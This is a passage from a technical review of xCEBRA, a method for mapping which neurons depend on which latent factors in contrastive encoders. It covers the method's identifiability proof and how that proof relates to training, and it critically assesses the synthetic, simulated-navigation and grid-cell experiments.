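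The linear form follows from the earlier work on contrastive learning, and the block structure comes from combining the two kinds of training. The pairs for the speed output depend on speed alone, so that output contains no alertness. The alertness output could still contain some speed, so B might have the rows (a, b) and (0, d). The appendix then concludes that B is block-diagonal without giving the intermediate step, which can be filled in for a loss based on squared distance. Alertness and speed change independently, so to fit the distances between successive samples, changes in the two must move the outputs in perpendicular directions. These directions are the columns of B, (a, 0) and (b, d), which are perpendicular only if ab = 0. If the encoder recovers alertness, a cannot be zero, so b must be zero.

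This argument needs the time-based loss to apply to all the outputs together. Where that is impossible, Schneider and colleagues suggest training the groups separately, and argue that independent factors still rule out any mapping between the groups. That is less convincing, because the encoder receives the neurons' activity, which contains both speed and alertness. A separate time-only output could pick up either from that activity, even if the two are independent and neither can be computed from the other.

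Given the block-diagonal B, the rest is linear algebra. Differentiating both sides with respect to z gives, by the chain rule,

J_f J_g = B

Multiplying on the right by the inverse of B gives

J_f (J_g B⁻¹) = I

where I is the identity matrix. The encoder's Jacobian is therefore a left inverse of J_g B⁻¹. A matrix with more rows than columns has many left inverses, and each one has the form

J_f = (J_g B⁻¹)⁺ + V

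The rows of V are perpendicular to the surface on which the data lie, while the rows of the pseudo-inverse lie along it. Their squared norms therefore add up. For the two-neuron encoder, the total of 0.361 consists of 0.306 from the pseudo-inverse and 0.055 from V. The norm is smallest when V = 0, which leaves J_f = (J_g B⁻¹)⁺. Taking the pseudo-inverse of both sides gives the result:

J_f⁺ = J_g B⁻¹

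In the example B is the identity, so J_f⁺ equals J_g, as in the table.

For a nonlinear g, the data lie on a curved surface, and the proof requires a single encoder for which V vanishes at every point on that surface. If the surface is smooth, an encoder could do this by first moving each sample to the nearest point on the surface and then computing the latent factors from that point. Its output would have no slope at right angles to the surface anywhere on it. Whether a trained network gets close to this function has to be tested empirically.

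### Zeros for groups, not single dimensions

Multiplying J_g by B⁻¹ keeps factors separate but can mix the dimensions within a factor. For example, if position has one dimension along each wall of the arena, its block of B⁻¹ might have the rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which is a 45-degree rotation with a change of scale. A neuron that responds only to movement along the first wall has the entries (1, 0) in J_g, and these become (1, 1). A pure speed cell has the entries (0, 0), which stay (0, 0) whatever the block contains. A zero for a single dimension of position therefore can't be interpreted on its own.

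So the proof guarantees less than the printed theorem, which compares the maps entry by entry. That comparison holds if every group has one dimension, because B is then diagonal and only rescales the columns. In the workshop paper, Schneider and colleagues likewise claimed to recover the map up to a separate scaling of each entry, which does not describe the mixing within groups with more than one dimension. The penalty cannot remove this mixing, because rotating a group's outputs leaves the sum of squared derivatives unchanged.

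Schneider and colleagues reply that a user can always resolve the linear ambiguity by specifying the dimensions, or more generally the directions in the latent space, to attribute to. This works well for a measured factor, such as the rat's position along each wall, which the camera records. If these readings are linearly related to the latent factor, a linear regression of the group's outputs on them can estimate the relevant block of B. Multiplying the matching columns of J_f⁺ by that block then recovers the original columns of J_g.

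A group trained on time alone has no such reference. If it contained both alertness and hunger, a user could pick two directions and compute scores for them, but could not tell from the recording which direction was alertness.

### The gap between the proof and the training

The proof solves the constrained problem of finding the encoder with the smallest Jacobian among all those whose similarities match the log ratio exactly. Training uses what Schneider and colleagues call a relaxation of that problem. Its loss adds the two goals together, so smaller derivatives can make up for a slightly worse fit. The contrastive loss is almost flat near its minimum, where a small departure barely raises it, so for any fixed λ above zero the best encoder will usually miss the exact solution by some amount. Minimizing the regularized loss therefore does not strictly guarantee the equation f(g(z)) = Bz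 from which the proof starts.

A simplified version of the example gives an idea of the size of the error. Replace the contrastive loss with the average squared error in recovering z₁ and z₂, and let them be independent with a variance of 1. The best linear encoder then has the pseudo-inverse

J_f⁺ = J_g + λ(J_g⁺)ᵀ

The error is λ times the neuron gradient of the smallest exact encoder, and that gradient has no zeros. With λ = 0.1, neuron 1 gets a false speed score of −0.004, while the smallest score for a real connection is about 1.01. Any sensible threshold would remove this error. The error grows when two factors drive the neurons in nearly the same proportions, because telling them apart requires an encoder with large derivatives.

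In this simplified problem, the best encoder has no slope off the plane for any positive λ, so a λ barely above zero would give the most accurate map if training ran to completion. But only the penalty reduces the off-plane slope, and a weak penalty reduces it slowly. A user with limited training steps therefore has reason to set λ high, up to the point where the contrastive loss begins to rise.

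## What the experiments found

Schneider and colleagues first tested xCEBRA on artificial data. They knew the mixing function, so they could check the estimated map against the true one. They then tested it on simulated neurons in a virtual arena and on recordings from a rat, for which nobody knows the true map.

### Synthetic data

For the main test, Schneider and colleagues generated 10 datasets of 100,000 samples, and each dataset used a different random neural network as its mixing function. The latent variables followed Brownian motion, a sequence of small random steps, inside a box from −1 to 1 in every dimension. Each sample had 50 output channels. One latent factor affected all 50 channels and the other affected only the last 25, so the correct map is zero only between the second factor and the first 25 channels. The second factor had two dimensions and came with an auxiliary variable.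 The first had two to seven dimensions, for a total of four to nine.

The measure was auROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen real connection gets a higher score than a randomly chosen absent one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Because auROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, it does not measure how well the recommended cutoff, the average score, works.

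Schneider and colleagues also made sure that every type of training recovered the auxiliary variable almost perfectly, with an R² close to 100% after a linear regression. The differences between the maps therefore don't come from some models decoding badly. With hybrid contrastive training, the average scores were:

| Attribution score | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron gradient | 79.2 | 88.0 |
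| Inverted neuron gradient | 87.9 | 98.2 |

About one pair of connections in five is in the wrong order without the inversion or the penalty, compared with about one in 55 with both. Each step alone increases the share of correctly ordered pairs by almost nine percentage points, and together they increase it by 19.

The strongest competitor was a much simpler method, ordinary supervised training, in which the network learns to predict the auxiliary variable directly. It scored 93.0 with the same penalty and the plain neuron gradient, and 79.2 without the penalty. The penalty alone therefore gives most of the improvement over an ordinary decoder, without contrastive learning, inversion or any proof. The full method adds another 5.2 points. The post-hoc significance tests do not compare these two combinations directly, because they average over either the penalty settings or the types of training.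 But the 95% confidence intervals, 97.4 to 98.9 for xCEBRA and 91.5 to 94.5 for the penalized decoder, do not overlap.

The simplified linear problem used earlier to estimate the penalty's error suggests why the penalized decoder does so well. In that problem, a stronger penalty moves the neuron gradient towards the covariance between the factor and each neuron, which is zero for every unconnected neuron if the factors are independent. In the three-neuron example, neuron 1's false speed score is half the size of neuron 2's true one when λ is close to zero, but only a seventh of it when λ is 10. The synthetic factors were independent, which may have improved this baseline's results. The same decoder would do worse with a rat that runs faster in the middle of the arena, because place cells would then covary with speed without depending on it.

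Inverting the Jacobian of the penalized decoder made no difference (92.9 against 93.0). This fits the theory, since a network trained on one factor has no outputs that account for the other. A supervised contrastive encoder, which also lacks those outputs, reached only 86.1 with the penalty and the inversion. The inversion therefore helped only when the encoder also had outputs trained on time. Schneider and colleagues note in the 2023 workshop paper that the advantage of hybrid training was clearest with many latent dimensions.

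In an analysis of variance over all the combinations, the penalty accounts for about a sixth of the variation in the scores, more than any other choice or combination of choices. About half of the variation comes from differences between individual datasets and training runs, which are typically five points in size. A single run on a single dataset is therefore a poor way to compare two methods that differ by only a few points.

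### A factor without measurements

In a second version of the test, the auxiliary variable belonged to the first factor, and the encoder had to find the second factor from time alone. A scientist faces the same problem when trying to find which neurons respond to a rat's alertness. Ordinary supervised training cannot be used here because there are no labels for the second factor.

xCEBRA scored 99.2, compared with 84.2 for the same method without the penalty. The penalized neuron gradient reached 91.9, and Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and feature ablation all scored between 85 and 88 on the same penalized models. These are the most distinctive results in the paper, since a decoder offers no alternative here. They come from favourable conditions, however. The hidden factor moved exactly as the time-based loss assumes, and everything else that affected the channels had a measurement.

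### Simulated navigation

Schneider and colleagues used RatInABox, a software toolbox that simulates an animal's movements and the firing of its neurons, to generate 2,000 seconds of movement at ten samples per second, or 20,000 time steps. They simulated 400 neurons, with 100 each of place cells, grid cells, head direction cells and speed cells. The auxiliary variable was position. A correct map connects position only to the place and grid cells.

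The table gives the auROC for ordinary supervised and hybrid contrastive training.

| Attribution method | Supervised, no penalty | Supervised, penalty | Hybrid, no penalty | Hybrid, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted neuron gradient | 68.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Neuron gradient | 63.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Shapley values, shuffled | 61.1 | 94.6 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Shapley values, zeros | 46.3 | 62.8 | 83.5 | 85.8 |
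| Integrated Gradients | 45.7 | 62.2 | 81.5 | 84.7 |
| Feature ablation | 45.8 | 96.2 | 86.5 | 78.3 |

An unpenalized decoder gives a poor map with all six attribution methods, and three of them do slightly worse than chance. Adding either the penalty or contrastive training alone raises the scores of both gradient methods to about 100. Supervised contrastive training also scored 100.0 with both, with or without the penalty. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether xCEBRA needs all its parts.

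The design of the simulation explains much of this. Each cell responds to only one of position, speed or head direction, so the encoder doesn't need to subtract an effect of speed from the position cells. When the factors drive separate sets of neurons, the Jacobian of the ideal encoder already has zeros in the right places, and inverting it doesn't change where they are. Real cells in the entorhinal cortex often combine position with direction or speed. A simulation with such cells would be a harder test and closer to the synthetic data, where 25 channels mixed both factors.

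Some of the low scores probably come from using zero as the reference value. A place cell is silent most of the time, so comparing its activity with zero shows no difference at those moments. On the full hybrid model, Shapley values scored 99.2 with shuffled activity as the reference and 85.8 with zeros.

### Computing costs

On the RatInABox data, computing the inverted neuron gradient for the full hybrid model took 32.5 seconds on an A5000 graphics processor. The plain neuron gradient took 26.9 seconds, so the inversion added only 5.6 seconds. Shapley values took 31.5 seconds with zeros and 39.3 with shuffled activity. Integrated Gradients took 199.5 seconds, and feature ablation, which reruns the network for each neuron it removes, took 659.8.

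Training takes far longer than attribution. The hybrid model with the penalty took 996 seconds to train, compared with 657 without it and 142 for a plain supervised decoder. A penalized decoder took 307 seconds and, with the neuron gradient, gave an equally good map of position on these data. xCEBRA's extra training time is easier to justify when neurons mix several factors, or when one of the factors has not been measured.

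### Recordings from grid cells

The only real recordings in the paper come from a dataset that Gardner and colleagues published in 2022. It contains the spikes of 128 grid cells from a rat moving around a two-dimensional arena. Schneider and colleagues trained a hybrid model with 14 outputs, four that followed the rat's position and ten that followed time alone. The position outputs could predict where the rat was in data left out of the model's training. As a control, Schneider and colleagues shuffled the neurons.

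Schneider and colleagues compared each cell's attribution to position with its grid score, a standard measure of how regular a cell's firing pattern is. To compute a grid score, one maps where the cell fires, correlates the map with shifted copies of itself, and then correlates the result with rotated copies of itself. A hexagonal lattice matches itself when rotated by 60 degrees but not by 30, so a large difference between the correlations at those two angles indicates a grid cell. They say that plotting attribution against grid score separates the cell types, but they do not report a correlation between them.

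This evidence is much weaker than the synthetic results. There is no true map to compare with, and the grid score is a poor substitute because it measures the shape of a firing pattern, not whether the cell depends on position. A place cell with a single firing field depends completely on position but can still have a low grid score. All 128 cells are supposed to be grid cells, so a correct map would connect every one to position, and the data can't test whether the method finds connections that don't exist. The comparison also uses attribution strength, but the theory covers only whether a connection exists. The shuffled control can show that the attribution scores depend on real neural activity, but not that they are correct.

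### How the proof's assumptions hold up

The proof assumes unlimited data. With 100,000 samples and more than nine latent dimensions, the encoder recovered the factors too poorly for a meaningful map, according to the workshop paper. Schneider and colleagues add that larger datasets allowed more dimensions. At the sampling rate of the RatInABox simulation, 100,000 samples are almost three hours of recording, which is long for one session with a rat. Sampling faster would give more data points, but neighbouring points would be more alike.

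The encoder also needs the right number of outputs, which an experimenter does not know in advance. Schneider and colleagues suggest training several models with each number of outputs, from different random starting points, and choosing the number at which the models agree best. They measure agreement as the R² between two models' outputs after a linear alignment, so the check does not require the true factors. They tried it on synthetic data with two factors of three dimensions each. For models trained on time alone, agreement rose from 80–85% with two outputs to almost 100% with five or six, then fell. For supervised contrastive training, agreement dropped after three outputs, the correct number, according to the paper's text, but the plot's caption gives the best value as five to six.

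For hybrid models, the check did not find the correct sizes for the time-only and supervised parts, which were (3,3). The best settings were instead (3,2), (2,3) and (2,2). Schneider and colleagues report that models chosen this way still had high auROC scores, but an encoder with too few outputs leaves out part of a factor, which can create false connections. The check is also slow. If each model took as long to train as the RatInABox hybrid model, testing nine settings with ten starting points each would take about a day on one processor.

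The identifiability guarantee also no longer applies when a model has too many outputs. The hybrid model for RatInABox had 14, although five numbers are enough to describe the simulated animal's position, speed and head direction, so the proof does not cover its score of 99.9. The method may tolerate surplus outputs, but this test was so easy that it gives little indication of how well.

Another assumption is that the factors change independently, and the synthetic factors were generated that way. The simulated rat's position, however, depends on its previous position and its velocity, so position and speed are linked over time. The map of position was still almost perfect, but in a real animal's behaviour the factors depend more on one another. For example, a rat may slow down near the walls and become more alert when it reaches food. The synthetic tests also applied the time-based loss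 to all outputs together, so they provide no support for training the groups separately.

The theory also requires a mixing function that is noiseless and one-to-one. For the synthetic data, Schneider and colleagues monitored the weight matrices of the mixing networks to keep them invertible. To study noise, they added Gaussian noise at six levels to the RatInABox data and compared the inverted neuron gradient with the other methods for every type of training. They plot the results but give no scores in the text. Independent noise in each neuron is easier to handle than the noise that real neurons share, because shared noise acts like the heartbeat in the two-channel example and the encoder would need an output for it.

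The map also has to include place cells, whose derivatives are zero outside their fields. The 100 simulated place cells show that summing the scores over time can capture such cells. But summing gives lower totals to cells that respond rarely. If two place cells have equally steep fields, and one field covers a tenth of the arena while the other covers half, the first cell's total will be a fifth of the second's. With noisy data, small errors also add up while a cell is silent, so a cell with a small field could fall below the threshold.

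### Later work

Searches of preprint servers, PubMed and the web up to December 2026 found no study that applies, replicates, extends or criticizes xCEBRA, and no public reviews of the paper. Researchers have used other measures to find out which signals matter in a CEBRA model. *Psychedelics align brain activity with context* estimated the contribution of each brain network by substituting its activity. *Deep neurobehavioral phenotyping uncovers neural fingerprints of locomotor deficits in Parkinson’s disease* used labels for behavioural states to compress 108 neural features into three outputs, and gave each feature an importance score based on F1, a measure of how accurately a decoder classifies those states. Both approaches measure how much a model relies on a signal, so they could give a high score to a suppressor variable.
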